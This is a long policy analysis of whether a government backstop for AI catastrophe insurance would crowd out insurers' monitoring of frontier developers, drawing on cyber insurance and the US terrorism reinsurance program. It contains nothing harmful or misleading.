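Many of the 37 authors also have a commercial interest in the subject. Four, including Trout, list AIUC as their affiliation, and AIUC maintains the safety standard that its policies depend on. Others work for the insurers QBE and Generali, the brokers Aon and Tysers, and Moody's, which sells catastrophe models. One works at Anthropic and another at OpenAI. A backstop could bring insurers and brokers more business, and give developers cover they can't buy today. The paper states that being listed as an author doesn't imply agreement with every claim, so the paper is not evidence that all 37 want a backstop.

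However, they criticize the terrorism program as a subsidy and suggest that the government could charge for an AI backstop, so their recommendations don't simply follow these interests.

Other sources for the case are less independent than they look. CSIS and Leung and colleagues both support the accumulation argument with the same remark by Kevin Kalinich of Aon, who warned that one provider's mistake could lead to "1,000 or 10,000 losses." Kalinich is one of the 37 authors, as is Bri Treece of Fathom, the nonprofit that funded the CSIS paper. The accumulation argument doesn't depend on who makes it, but the claim that a backstop would lead insurers to enter the market relies heavily on people who work in or near that market.

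Another reason Trout and colleagues want a promise in place before a disaster is that they fear insurers would abandon AI after the first large loss, as they abandoned terrorism after September 11. In their worst case, an AI disaster causing about $100 billion of direct damage could cost the US economy several trillion dollars over five years, partly because businesses could no longer get cover. That estimate is based on scenarios for large cyberattacks, so it is only a rough guide to AI. An exit by insurers could also weaken monitoring, because insurers learn a great deal from paying claims, and those that leave have little chance to apply what they learned to the remaining developers.

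### The bailout that everyone expects

Public money might cover AI losses even without a formal backstop, though the comparison so far has assumed it would not. Trout and colleagues doubt that a government could refuse a rescue, and they call government society's *de facto* insurer of last resort. AI companies may already be too important to let fail. Trout and colleagues cite an estimate that the leading AI-related companies account for about three-quarters of the S&P 500's returns since ChatGPT launched.

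Suppose an insurer covers the full $10 billion without a backstop but thinks there is an even chance that the government would pay everything above $2.8 billion. Its expected cost from an accident is then $6.4 billion, so the monitoring is worth $12.8 million a year to it, compared with $20 million if it expected no help. Enacting the backstop would reduce the value to $5.6 million in either case. That is a loss of $7.2 million for the insurer that expected help, half the $14.4 million loss for one that did not.

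The argument is weaker if the government would compensate only the people harmed by an AI system and let the developer and its insurer go bankrupt. That would not protect the developer's shareholders, although expecting it might make potential victims less likely to buy insurance of their own.

A bailout after a disaster also comes too late to require better precautions. Trout and colleagues suggest that a government promising cover in advance could require security measures, transparency and financial contributions from the industry in return. A developer might then have to protect its models against theft and give insurers its test results before the public layer would cover it. Both conditions would help a private insurer monitor the developer. Trout adds in the 2024 proposal for a mandatory state scheme that collecting payments in advance can reduce the public's exposure.

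The government has this leverage only if developers need the promise. If joining is voluntary, a developer that dislikes the terms can decline and still hope for a free bailout. Trout's proposal avoids this by making the scheme compulsory for anyone training a model above a certain size. But a government that can make developers join could presumably require the same safety measures by law, without promising any money. The bargain is most useful where lawmakers would accept a backstop with conditions but not direct regulation.

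An explicit promise also doesn't have to involve private insurers. Trout's scheme deliberately leaves them out so that the state can act on developers' incentives directly. Replacing an implicit bailout with such a scheme might make developers more careful, but it would not lead private insurers to monitor them.

This argument doesn't apply to existential catastrophes. Trout notes that a government couldn't pay for one either, so the prospect of a costly bailout gives it no financial reason to act in advance.

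### Does a backstop cost nothing if it never pays?

CSIS's claim that an untriggered backstop costs nothing is doubtful even for taxpayers, because they carry the risk of a payout whether or not one happens. In the running example, the state has a 0.5 percent chance each year of paying $7.2 billion, so the promise costs it an average of $36 million a year, even though there is a 78 percent chance that it would pay nothing over 50 years.

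CSIS might answer that a capable private market would make a payout much less likely than this. But the promise of a payout can change prices and investment even if none is made. The best evidence for this comes from supporters of backstops. Hubbard, a former chairman of the White House's Council of Economic Advisers, and Deal, a consultant, estimated in 2004 what would happen if the US terrorism program expired. Even with no new attack, they expected GDP to be $53 billion, or 0.4 percent, lower within three years, with about 326,000 fewer jobs. Insurance would become more expensive or harder to get, which would raise business costs and lower the value of commercial buildings. They expected some of these effects to begin before the program ended.

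Those figures call for caution. Six insurance and financial industry bodies paid for the study while Congress was deciding whether to renew the program. Congress renewed it, so the forecast was never tested. Hubbard and Deal also report that terrorism insurance prices generally stabilized or fell in the program's first two years, and that more businesses bought cover. Insurers were also recovering from the losses of 2001 then, which might explain part of the change. The direction of the effect is still easy to believe, since an insurer sets its price according to what it might have to pay.

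Hubbard and Deal present these effects as benefits, and they may well be. But they also mean that a backstop affects insurers even if it is never used. Supporters rely on this, because a backstop can bring insurers into the market only if it changes their behavior before any disaster. The same influence could discourage insurers from monitoring developers, as critics fear.

CSIS is more cautious about timing. It wants the government to build a database of AI incidents first, and warns that a backstop approved without loss data would be "authorized in the dark." The data would help show which losses private insurers can bear. But while the government waits, insurers that expect Congress to act may put off building their own expertise until they know how much of the risk they will have to keep.

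## The case that there is little monitoring to lose

Daniel Schwarcz, an insurance law professor, and Josephine Wolff, a professor of cybersecurity policy, expect liability insurers to do little to make AI safer. They doubt the assumption, shared by critics and supporters of a backstop, that an insurer with enough money at stake will monitor its clients. If they are right, there is little monitoring for a backstop to crowd out, and a backstop is unlikely to encourage more.

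Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI*, draw their evidence from cyber insurance, which covers losses from data breaches, ransomware and other computer attacks. In October 2012, the Department of Homeland Security gathered experts to discuss how to help this market grow. Officials hoped that insurers would learn from claims which precautions worked, and then offer discounts to clients that took them. Insurers could also change their terms every year, while a regulator might need years to pass a single rule. The market grew, but Schwarcz and Wolff conclude that it did little to improve clients' security.

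They reach this conclusion by tracing how insurers collected data, assessed clients and set prices over about two decades, and then ask which of the same obstacles AI insurers will face. Neither that article nor its companion, *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025), compares the security of insured companies with that of similar uninsured ones. Their evidence is therefore better on how insurers behave than on how much harm insurers prevent.

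Trout has answered them in a short article and a longer academic one, and concedes several of their points. Trout's employer, AIUC, benefits if people believe that insurers make AI safer, but it did not fund the research. The Centre for the Governance of AI and the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative supported it.

### Questionnaires and scans

A cyber insurer usually assesses an applicant with a long questionnaire. The insurer may ask whether the company encrypts its data or uses multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. Schwarcz and Wolff point out that even a truthful yes can mislead, because a company might encrypt its data badly or leave some old accounts with only a password. Other questions are hard to answer. *Entity-Specific Cyber Risk Assessment using InsurTech Empowered Risk Factors* (2025) gives the example of annual spending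 on IT security, which many companies don't budget for separately. Some applicants also mislead insurers on purpose.

A technical inspection would reveal more than a form, but Schwarcz and Wolff report that brokers and clients press insurers to keep assessments light. An insurer that insists on intrusive tests can lose the client to a rival that only requires a form. Schwarcz and Wolff expect the same pressure in AI, where the systems are harder to assess and most insurers have no one qualified to assess them.

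Trout replies that cyber insurers have recently begun to overcome this problem. They now scan clients' systems continuously for weaknesses, and some get information about clients' security settings from the big cloud companies. According to Trout and colleagues, an automated scan takes minutes, so insurers can cover small businesses profitably. Large clients with complicated risks still need a manual assessment.

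A frontier developer is a large client with complicated risks. An insurer that scanned its network might learn that thieves could steal a model, but not how the developer trained the model or what its safety tests found before release. Red-teaming tests the model itself, and an insurer could do this to a public model without much help from the developer, but it would need the developer's permission to test an unreleased one.

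There is also some doubt about how much the new tools have changed cyber insurance. CSIS says the market matured without building the infrastructure to verify what clients claim. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, cites a 2021 study by Shauhin Talesh and Bryan Cunningham, who found that new data and technology had changed how insurers advertise and price their policies but had only a minimal, largely symbolic effect on what insurers do. The study may predate some of the improvements Trout describes.

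### Requiring basic protections

Insurers that can't measure security precisely can still refuse to cover companies that lack basic protections. Trout notes that cyber insurers now agree on requiring several, including multi-factor authentication and software that checks each computer for signs of an attack. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits insurers' nervousness in the 2010s with making multi-factor authentication standard.

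Trout and colleagues think, however, that reinsurers and oversight bodies could have pushed insurers to demand such protections much earlier, which might have reduced the surge in ransomware around 2020. Insurers were competing hard for clients at the time, and an insurer that demanded more than its rivals risked losing business.

Schwarcz and Wolff acknowledge that insurers often require these protections, but say insurers lack good evidence about which ones work best. The problem is worse in AI, where experts agree on little beyond the general value of audits, testing and transparency. Trout suggests insurers could start by requiring defenses against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an AI system reads. These defenses would make AI agents safer to use, but they wouldn't help anyone decide whether a new model is too dangerous to release.

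### Prices that ignore safety

Schwarcz and Wolff's most damaging evidence is that most cyber insurers set premiums by a company's revenue and industry. A client that improves its security therefore pays about the same as before, and may reasonably conclude that its insurer doesn't care about the improvement.

Trout accepts that AI insurers may have to price this crudely, but argues that crude premiums would still restrain how much developers do. Suppose, using invented figures, that a developer pays $10 million a year for cover. If it spends $5 million on tests that halve its risk, its premium stays the same, but if it doubles in size, its premium rises to $20 million. Trout thinks this restraint would be useful because competition may be pushing developers to release products faster and more widely than is good for society. Cyber insurance has been profitable with this kind of pricing,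 which suggests that insurers can get the overall price about right even when they can't tell careful clients from careless ones.

The restraint would probably be weak for a frontier developer, though. Based on conversations with insurers, Trout estimates that a policy of up to a few hundred million dollars against AI catastrophes would cost 6 to 10 percent of its limit a year, or $18 million to $30 million for $300 million of cover. OpenAI projected revenue of $13 billion for 2025, and $30 million is less than a quarter of one percent of that. A premium that small is unlikely to slow down a company racing for market share.

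Premiums may reflect the risk of the worst accidents least. In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, Weil (2026) argues for making developers buy liability insurance, but doubts that extreme and very unlikely catastrophes would affect its price. An insurer with $1 billion of capital would go bankrupt after either a $10 billion or a $100 billion accident, so it has no financial reason to charge more for the risk of the larger one. However, Weil argues that many precautions, such as closer monitoring of what AI agents do, work against both ordinary and extreme accidents.

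### Missing evidence

Cyber insurers had little data to learn from at first because companies kept most attacks secret. State laws required companies to report breaches of personal information, but not ransomware or espionage. Attackers also changed their methods, so one year's claims were a poor guide to the next year's. A wave of ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020 surprised insurers, who then doubled or tripled many clients' premiums.

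Insurers made the shortage worse by keeping their data from one another. Several major insurers began pooling it only in 2021, through the company CyberAcuView. Trout and colleagues think AI insurers could share data more easily, because information such as how often a model invents facts doesn't help attackers or expose anyone's personal details. That information could still help someone suing the developer.

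Fear of lawsuits has already limited what cyber insurers can learn from claims. After an attack, an insurer often supplies lawyers to oversee the investigation. Schwarcz and Wolff report that these lawyers sometimes don't want anyone to record which safeguards the client had in place, since a plaintiff could use the record in court. The insurer then can't learn from its own claims which safeguards work. Trout concedes this point and adds that the lawyers sometimes stop outside investigators from sharing their findings even with the client. Withholding them may reduce the client's legal risk but make another attack more likely.

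Both sides want the law to fix this. Schwarcz and Wolff favor mandatory incident reporting, audits and tests for AI, and regret that the United States waited until 2022 to pass a broader reporting law for cyberattacks. Trout also wants more disclosure, but puts more weight on strict liability, under which a company must pay for harm it causes even if it was not careless. Lawyers then gain less by hiding evidence of carelessness, so preventing accidents becomes a better investment. Trout's example is workplace injuries. After American states made employers clearly liable for them in the 1910s, insurers sent in inspectors and safety engineers, and injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945. Machines and working practices also improved in those years, so insurers were not responsible for the whole decline.

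### When insurance can reduce harm

In an academic article, Trout examines when insurance reduces overall harm because the insurer's monitoring outweighs the moral hazard its cover creates.

An insurer can correct a client's carelessness only if the client would take too little care without insurance. Trout thinks frontier developers do take too little care, especially to prevent catastrophes. They compete to release models quickly, and founders of young technology companies tend to be overconfident. Developers may also expect the government to rescue them.

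Whether an insurer can correct this depends partly on the size of the policy and the kind of accident. Insurance professionals told Trout that policies above about $100 million get far more attention than smaller ones. Trout also argues that an insurer covering frequent small losses can sell cheap policies and learn from the claims, but one that knowingly covers a catastrophe can't safely wait for the first claim. Research on pollution insurance fits this pattern. The insurance seems to have had little benefit, or even to have made companies more careless, where spills were small and frequent, but it seems to have reduced harm from catastrophic risks such as leaking storage tanks.

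Trout expects the best results from specialized insurers, particularly mutuals, and from markets where one insurer covers most of an industry and so keeps most of the benefit of its safety research. Clear and strict liability also helps. Without it, a dominant insurer might prefer low safety standards, because courts often judge whether a company was careless by comparing it with the rest of its industry.

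Cyber insurance meets few of these conditions. Most policies are small or exclude catastrophes, and the harm usually comes from criminals whom the insurer can't influence. Trout and colleagues cite estimates that insurance pays for only 1 to 10 percent of the economy's cyber losses. The cyber record is therefore good evidence of how insurers would treat thousands of businesses that use AI agents, but weaker evidence of how an insurer would treat a single developer if it had several billion dollars at stake.

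No such insurer exists yet, however. Trout doesn't expect the market to produce one on its own, and proposes that the government make frontier developers buy about $2 billion or more of catastrophe cover from an independent insurer. So Trout's forecast for the current market is close to Schwarcz and Wolff's. They disagree mainly about whether the government should try to improve insurance or regulate AI companies directly.

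Trout's framework also needs more testing. It combines economic theory with case studies from other industries, and Trout says it would benefit from more empirical work.

### Do frontier developers need insurers?

The less a client needs insurance, the weaker an insurer's threat to refuse it. AI developers need general liability and cyber policies because large business customers practically insist that their suppliers have them. But those policies almost always exclude the worst disasters, such as a failure of critical infrastructure, and neither customers nor the law appears to require developers to buy separate cover for such disasters.

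The richest developers could pay for a very large accident themselves. Trout considers a $20 billion claim, about the most private insurers could cover for one company. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each had net assets of hundreds of billions of dollars in 2025. The same claim would probably have bankrupted the smaller start-ups. OpenAI and Anthropic were in between, because their survival would have depended on whether investors put in more money. Both have grown quickly since, so they may now be closer to the richest group.

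As Weil points out, a company gains little by insuring against damages that would exceed everything it owns. A developer without insurance would go bankrupt, and its victims would bear the rest of the loss. If it bought insurance, it would pay premiums every year, mostly for the victims' benefit.

Developers can also insure themselves. Google and Microsoft already own captive insurers, and Trout expects the largest AI companies to use captives for AI catastrophes too. A captive is cheaper than an outside insurer and lets the parent company reveal less about its business. Some AI companies have considered setting aside investors' money to pay claims, as Wolff reports in Tufts Now's *As AI use gives rise to major legal claims* (2026).

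If a public backstop accepts captives, a developer could get government cover without letting any independent insurer examine its models. A private reinsurer might still demand to see the models before reinsuring the captive, but the developer would need less private reinsurance if the government covered the largest losses.

Developers may still want insurance. OpenAI reportedly tried to buy more than it could get. Such unmet demand gives an insurer willing to cover developers some bargaining power, although few insurers are willing.

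Uncertain liability weakens demand further. Eastland reported that when the administration embraced legal liability in October 2026, it was still unsettled whether AI companies are legally responsible for preventing misuse of their models. In November, officials urged an easing that would last at least 12 months, but according to Eastland it concerned action by regulators, so it wouldn't by itself stop victims from suing. It could even help insurers if agencies shared what they learned.

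### What insurers check today

The clearest existing example of a safety condition in AI insurance is AIUC-1, the standard for AI agents that AIUC uses to decide whom to cover. Its promoters know the frontier companies well. Trout, Dattani and Kvist's *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure* describes Rajiv Dattani, a co-founder of AIUC, as a former chief operating officer of METR, which evaluates AI models. AIUC's chief executive, Rune Kvist, used to work at Anthropic.

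Trout and colleagues want certification standards to cover matters such as how a company that builds agents filters their outputs, what data the agents can reach, and when a human takes over. A company that needs a certificate to get insurance or reassure its customers has a reason to improve these controls, and repeated testing makes it harder to neglect them afterwards.

But the certificate doesn't cover the training or release of the underlying model, which often belongs to another company. Trout and colleagues' plan for AI insurance also focuses on companies that build on these models or use them. In a later stage, the model providers would give insurers data on how their customers use AI. This would help insurers monitor the customers, but the developers themselves would not be inspected.

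No insurer is publicly known to have changed how a frontier developer trains a model or decides to release one. Developers' insurance contracts are private, so they could contain conditions on training or release that outsiders don't know about. Weil describes one possible condition, under which a large new training run, or a decision to let anyone download a model, would oblige the insurer to reassess the developer and perhaps change the policy's terms. Insurers already do this in other industries when a client's business changes substantially.

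Congress may create outside checks on developers before insurers do. In July 2026, members of the House introduced the FRONTIER Act, which keeps the licensed verifiers proposed in the Great American AI Act. Weil objects that developers would choose and pay their own verifiers, giving the verifiers a reason to be lenient. An insurer might use the verifiers' audits anyway, since they would cost less than building its own team.

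### What a backstop could still prevent

A backstop enacted today would displace almost no monitoring of frontier developers, because almost none is visible. It is harder to know what monitoring insurers would have learned to do by the 2030s or 2040s without a backstop. If Abraham and Sharkey are right that AI insurance will grow as cyber insurance did, monitoring might also come late.

Wolff, despite her doubts about AI insurance, writes that cyber insurers became better at recommending safeguards as incidents and data accumulated. They did so without a general federal backstop for cyber catastrophes. Insurers asked for one at various times, but it was never clear which risks the government would cover or what it would want in return. Public money therefore can't explain why their monitoring was weak for so long, nor did it shield them from the ransomware losses of 2019 and 2020. They began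 pooling data soon after those losses, which suggests, but doesn't prove, that expensive claims pushed them to cooperate.

A backstop that attached only at catastrophic losses would probably have left that pressure in place, because ransomware losses came from many separate claims. Insurers of frontier developers may not be able to learn as gradually. They would have only a handful of clients, so their first large loss could come from a single enormous accident, and the state would pay for much of it.

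Researchers who studied an AI backstop five years after it began might find that insurers monitored developers no less than before. But they could overlook a later loss of monitoring, because without the backstop insurers might have hired inspectors in year fifteen.

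## Did the US terrorism program displace private reinsurance?

No government has tried a backstop for AI losses, so the fullest evidence on crowding out comes from the American terrorism program. Terrorism resembles the AI risks that worry insurers most. Losses are rare but can be enormous, there is little data for pricing them, and insurers were excluding them when the federal government intervened. Since 2002, the government has promised insurers free reinsurance for the worst losses. If free public cover drives out private reinsurers, this program should have done so.

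Private reinsurers came back to the terrorism market while the US program was running, although some early critics had expected the program to displace them. Insurers now buy a lot of terrorism reinsurance, but they might have bought even more without the program, and the figures that seem to show rapid growth don't all measure the same thing.

### After September 11

The US Treasury's Federal Insurance Office, which helps run the program, reports that the September 11 attacks cost insurers about $59 billion in 2024 dollars and that reinsurers reimbursed about two-thirds of it (*Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program*, 2026). Most reinsurers then withdrew from terrorism coverage, and insurers tried to follow, because neither had public data or models for pricing another attack, according to Webel's *Terrorism Risk Insurance* (2022). By early 2002, regulators in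 45 states had let insurers exclude terrorism from standard commercial policies (Brown, Cummins and colleagues, *An Empirical Analysis of the Economic Impact of Federal Terrorism Reinsurance*, 2004). Insurers couldn't exclude it from workers' compensation, because state law requires that insurance to cover injuries at work whatever the cause.

The insurance industry first proposed a reinsurance company that insurers would own together, with the government paying whatever the company couldn't. Officials worried that this arrangement would become permanent. In October 2001 the Bush administration instead proposed a temporary program of free federal reinsurance. Its supporters argued that the government didn't know what price to charge, and that charging would require a new bureaucracy, which might make the program harder to close.

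In *Federal Terrorism Risk Insurance*, Brown, Kroszner and Jenn also concluded that a temporary program could be worth its cost if it gave private companies time to build capacity. But they called the program's price of zero a "probably insurmountable impediment" to the return of private reinsurance.

### How the program shares a loss

Under the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act (TRIA), commercial insurers must offer terrorism cover on much the same terms as the rest of the policy. The law doesn't set the price, and customers can decline the offer. The government shares an insurer's losses only if the Treasury certifies the attack as terrorism.

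Suppose an insurer earned $5 billion in premiums last year from the types of insurance the program covers, and then loses $3 billion in a certified attack. Its deductible is 20 percent of those premiums, or $1 billion. Of the remaining $2 billion, the insurer pays 20 percent ($400 million) and the government pays 80 percent ($1.6 billion). The government pays nothing unless the whole industry's insured losses for the year exceed $200 million. Once those losses reach $100 billion, neither the government nor an insurer that has met its deductible has to pay more.

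The government may then get its money back. Repayment is compulsory when the industry has paid less than a set threshold, which is $58.7 billion in 2026. If this insurer was the only one with losses, the industry has paid just $1.4 billion, so the Treasury must collect 140 percent of what it paid, or $2.24 billion. It does this through surcharges on commercial policies across the country, including those of customers who declined terrorism cover. After a moderate attack, the program therefore works like a loan to the insurers that lost money, except that the whole industry's customers repay it with a markup. After a very large attack, the Treasury can choose whether to recover its money.

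The surcharge does little to help private reinsurers compete with this free cover, because the customers of an insurer's rivals would pay much of it.

According to Webel, the government had never certified an attack or made a payment as of 2022. The 2013 Boston bombing didn't qualify because insured losses in the relevant types of insurance were below the $5 million minimum. The Federal Insurance Office estimates that insurers, not counting captives, earned about $64.1 billion in terrorism premiums between 2003 and 2025.

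### How much insurers bear themselves

Congress has renewed the program four times, and insurers now bear a much larger share of losses than they did at first.

| Rule | 2003 | 2010 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deductible, as a share of the insurer's premiums in the previous year | 7% | 20% | 20% |
| Federal share of losses above the deductible | 90% | 85% | 80% |
| Industry losses that trigger federal payments | No trigger | $100 million | $200 million |
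| Threshold for compulsory repayment | $10 billion | $27.5 billion | $58.7 billion |
| Cap on total losses | $100 billion | $100 billion | $100 billion |

The 2005 and 2015 renewals shifted losses to insurers. The 2005 renewal cut the federal share, added the trigger and dropped several types of insurance, including commercial car insurance. The 2007 renewal made no similar cuts and extended the program to attacks by domestic terrorists. The 2015 renewal cut the federal share again and raised the trigger in steps. The 2019 renewal changed little besides the expiry date.

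Deductibles also grow without any new law, because they are a percentage of premiums. Insurers earned $327 billion in premiums in 2025 on the types of insurance the program covers, so their deductibles add up to about $65 billion. Jaffee and Russell put the total for 2007 at $36.4 billion.

The program now runs until December 31, 2027. Bills for a further long-term extension were pending in Congress when the Federal Insurance Office reported in June 2026.

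### What investors thought of the law

Like Jaffee and Russell, the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense criticized free federal cover. It told Congress in 2013 that the program was crowding out what would otherwise be a vibrant private market. *The Long-Term Availability and Affordability of Insurance for Terrorism Risk* (2014), a report by the President's Working Group on Financial Markets (the Treasury and three financial regulators), recorded this objection but did not test it.

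Brown and colleagues tried to test the law's effects using stock prices. If investors thought the program would help insurers, banks and property owners, those companies' shares should have risen on news that made the law more likely. The study looked at 13 such events, from the first proposals in October 2001 to the president's signature in November 2002. Some of the events were setbacks for the law. In simplified form, the study modeled each company's share price like this:

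R = α + βM + γD + ε

R is the share's return on a given day and M is the return on the whole stock market. α and β describe how the share normally moves, based on the previous 250 to 400 trading days, and ε is random noise. D is 1 on a day near the event and 0 otherwise, so γ measures how far the share departed from its usual pattern. The study added up these departures over several days around each event, then averaged them across each industry.

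Most of the results were unfavorable to the law. Over the 11 trading days centered on the Senate's final vote, shares of property and casualty insurers, which would have to offer terrorism cover, fell 2.95 percent relative to their usual pattern. Shares of life insurers fell 4.68 percent, and shares of insurance agents and brokers fell 5.03 percent. Shares of banks, transportation companies and real estate investment trusts, which own commercial property, also fell. Bank and real estate trust shares rose when negotiations over an earlier version collapsed in December 2001.

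Investors may have expected the program to hold back a more efficient private market, but Brown and colleagues give two other explanations. The law took away insurers' right to refuse terrorism cover, which could hurt them only if they had good reasons to refuse it. The law may also have replaced an unwritten promise of generous federal aid with a limited scheme, so that companies at risk of attack expected less help than before.

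The fall in brokers' shares is the most interesting result for the displacement argument. Brokers earn commissions on premiums and don't pay claims, so they shouldn't have been hurt when insurers lost the right to refuse cover. Investors may have expected the program to reduce premiums, and so commissions. But lower premiums should have helped property owners, whose shares also fell. Life insurers' shares fell further than property insurers' shares, even though the law excluded life insurers.

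The study's results also varied between events. Bank shares rose in June 2002 on news that the Senate's bill was moving forward, and transportation companies rose on several pieces of good news for the law. The Senate vote and the president's signature were only four trading days apart, so their negative results partly cover the same days. The study is decent evidence that investors didn't think the program would benefit the economy, but weak evidence of displacement, because share prices don't measure how much reinsurance anyone would have sold without the program.

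The private market may have been starting to recover before the law passed. Brown and colleagues found that increases in commercial premiums began to slow sharply in the third quarter of 2002, and that some terrorism cover was already available. The market had recovered from Hurricane Andrew in 1992 and the Northridge earthquake in 1994 without a federal backstop, as new capital came in and reinsurance prices eventually fell, although reinsurance for the largest natural disasters remained scarce.

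### Where the government didn't compete

If free federal cover was what kept private companies away, they should have been more willing to provide cover where the government offered none. Group life insurance, which employers buy for their workers, has never been part of the program, yet a 2006 federal review found that group life policies covering terrorism were generally available and affordable, according to *Market Conditions for Terrorism Risk Insurance* (President's Working Group on Financial Markets, 2010). The same review found that insurers and reinsurers were covering attacks by domestic terrorists, which the program excluded until 2007.

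So private companies could cover some terrorism without a backstop. But September 11 cost life insurers only about $3 billion, and insurers may have expected domestic attacks to be smaller than foreign ones. We can learn little from these two examples about whether private companies would have covered a $50 billion attack on Manhattan.

The government also pays nothing toward the deductible. Insurers could buy private reinsurance for it, but by 2010 many didn't want to. In a survey by the reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter, 83 percent of reinsurance underwriters said they were looking for new or expanded terrorism business. Prices for terrorism reinsurance had fallen by about half in 2007 and 2008, yet insurers were buying less of it. According to one large insurer's comments, the industry was keeping about 80 percent of the risk.

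The program provided no free coverage inside the deductible, so direct competition from it cannot explain reinsurers' spare capacity and falling prices there. Insurers may have grown less worried as the years passed without another major attack. The program may also have had an indirect effect, because an insurer that knows the state will pay for most of a disaster may feel more comfortable keeping the first part of the loss.

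### Did the program bring reinsurers in?

Supporters believe reinsurers returned because the program limits how much they can lose. In an industry-funded study for Analysis Group, a consulting firm, Hubbard and Deal credit the program with improving the market this way.

The President's Working Group on Financial Markets concluded in 2014 that private reinsurers couldn't provide as much cover as the program did. Its evidence came mostly from written comments, meetings with interested parties, and data from the brokers Aon and Marsh. Of the 29 organizations that sent comments, all except the Cato Institute expected some harm to the price or availability of terrorism cover if the program ended. Most of those 28 presumably knew the market far better than outsiders did, but many were insurers, brokers and policyholders who benefited from free federal cover.

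The Federal Insurance Office has much better data and reaches a similar view. Its 2026 report finds that private reinsurance capacity has improved significantly since the aftermath of September 11, and says that commenters credit the program for much of the improvement. The office has seen no sign that the program discourages insurers from offering cover, but Congress asked it only about this effect on insurers, and not whether the program displaces reinsurers.

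The Reinsurance Association of America, the reinsurers' trade association, is among the program's supporters. It told the Treasury that private participation is "contingent on the continued presence of TRIP," the program's official abbreviation. Established reinsurers would probably complain if the government were taking business they wanted. The program seems to suit them because insurers must offer terrorism cover and so need reinsurance, while the government takes most of the losses that could ruin a reinsurer. But the association's support doesn't show whether free federal cover kept other companies out of the market, because companies that might have entered have no trade association to speak for them.

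The American Academy of Actuaries also supported renewal before the 2014 expiry, but acknowledged that the program "is not designed to cultivate a private market for terrorism risk insurance."

### From $8 billion to $76.6 billion?

The Treasury put private reinsurance capacity for terrorism at $4 billion to $6 billion in 2005 and $6 billion to $8 billion in 2014. In its figures for 2023, insurers other than captives reported $76.6 billion of reinsurance for a single terrorism loss. If these figures were comparable, private reinsurance would have grown roughly tenfold in nine years while the federal government offered reinsurance for free.

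The early and recent figures aren't comparable. The early figures were industry estimates of how much reinsurance was available across the United States, largely from the Reinsurance Association of America, which surveyed brokers and underwriters. The recent figure is the sum of the limits on the reinsurance that insurers bought.

Suppose 100 insurers each buy $500 million of reinsurance against a terrorist attack. Together they have bought $50 billion. But a bomb in Chicago might affect only ten of them, and their reinsurers would then owe at most $5 billion. The reinsurers can use the same capital to back policies in Houston and Seattle, because they don't expect attacks on all three cities at once. (Accumulation risk would leave them less room to do this with AI.)

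The total also includes reinsurance that insurers bought mainly for other reasons. Many reinsurers cover conventional terrorism as part of a larger contract for hurricanes and other natural disasters. An insurer that buys $1 billion of hurricane reinsurance may therefore report $1 billion of terrorism reinsurance too.

The apparent jump in capacity also came when the method of estimating it changed. In May 2014, the Government Accountability Office's *Terrorism Insurance* urged the Treasury to collect better data on the program. The Treasury first asked insurers for data in 2016 and made reporting compulsory in 2017. It has reported expanded capacity since those surveys began. Some of that growth is probably real. Worldwide reinsurance capital rose by nearly 85 percent between 2014 and 2025, and Marsh describes capacity for terrorism as abundant. But if terrorism capacity had grown only as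 fast as reinsurance capital, the 2014 estimate would have risen to less than $15 billion by 2025.

Each set of figures is more useful by itself. The newer data show reinsurance purchases of $74.6 billion in 2022 and $76.6 billion in 2023, and the Federal Insurance Office says purchases have stayed relatively constant. In the older estimates, capacity rose after Congress cut the federal role in 2005, then stayed at about $6 billion to $8 billion while the program's terms changed little. The older pattern is roughly what we would expect if private reinsurers expand when the government reduces its role. The evidence is weak, though, because the estimates are so imprecise that the ranges from before and after the cut both include $6 billion, and because reinsurers were still rebuilding their capital in 2005.

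Newer data show that private reinsurance returned while the federal program existed, but mostly to cover the losses that the government leaves to insurers. This refutes the strongest prediction of displacement, in which Brown and colleagues wrote that free federal cover "virtually guarantees" that private reinsurance would not return during the program.

### Reinsurance above the deductible

In 2025, 69.4 percent of the terrorism reinsurance that non-captive insurers bought covered losses above their deductibles. At first sight this looks like strong evidence against displacement, because the government offers free cover for losses above the deductible.

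However, the government pays only 80 percent of those losses, and private reinsurance can cover the insurer's 20 percent co-pay. In the example above, the insurer owed $400 million of the $2 billion in losses over its deductible. Suppose it had bought private reinsurance for the whole $400 million. The data would look the same whether the program had displaced private cover or added to it, because that depends on how much the insurer would have bought for the same losses without the program. If it would have bought $1 billion, the program displaced $600 million of private cover, but if it would have bought only $100 million, the program added $300 million.

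An insurer may also need reinsurance above its deductible because the program pays nothing when the industry's losses are below the $200 million trigger. A small insurer with a $20 million deductible, for example, could lose $100 million in an attack that costs the whole industry $150 million and get no federal money.

The 69.4 percent figure therefore shows that private and public cover can coexist at the same level of loss. In an AI backstop, a co-pay share would likewise give private reinsurers something to sell even after the public layer begins to pay. The figure doesn't show whether reinsurers would sell more if the government paid nothing.

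Investors outside the reinsurance industry have almost entirely avoided terrorism risk. The Federal Insurance Office knows of only two catastrophe bond programs for terrorism, both sponsored by government-backed pools in Britain and France. Free federal cover may have removed American insurers' reason to issue such bonds. But Marsh told Congress in 2013 that investors had their own reasons to avoid terrorism risk, including the risk that an attack would also hurt their other investments.

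### Nuclear, biological, chemical and radiological attacks

Insurers most often exclude nuclear, biological, chemical and radiological (NBCR) attacks. The largest conventional attack in one set of models, a truck bomb in Manhattan, would cost insurers about $38 billion. The American Academy of Actuaries estimated that an NBCR attack on New York could cost $778 billion, almost eight times the program's cap.

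The program covers nuclear, biological, chemical and radiological (NBCR) attacks if the insurer's policy does. But an insurer that excludes NBCR damage from all causes can also exclude it for terrorism, so the requirement to offer terrorism cover has little effect on NBCR cover. Most insurers avoided NBCR risk before 2001, and the program had done little to change that by 2006. More insurers now accept some of the risk, and Marsh expects others to enter the market, but the Federal Insurance Office finds that NBCR cover is still much more limited than cover for conventional attacks, especially in big cities.

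Private reinsurance is even scarcer. In 2010 Swiss Re estimated that only $1 billion to $2 billion was available for nuclear, biological, chemical and radiological attacks. The Reinsurance Association of America still describes it as "challenging to secure" in the center of the largest cities.

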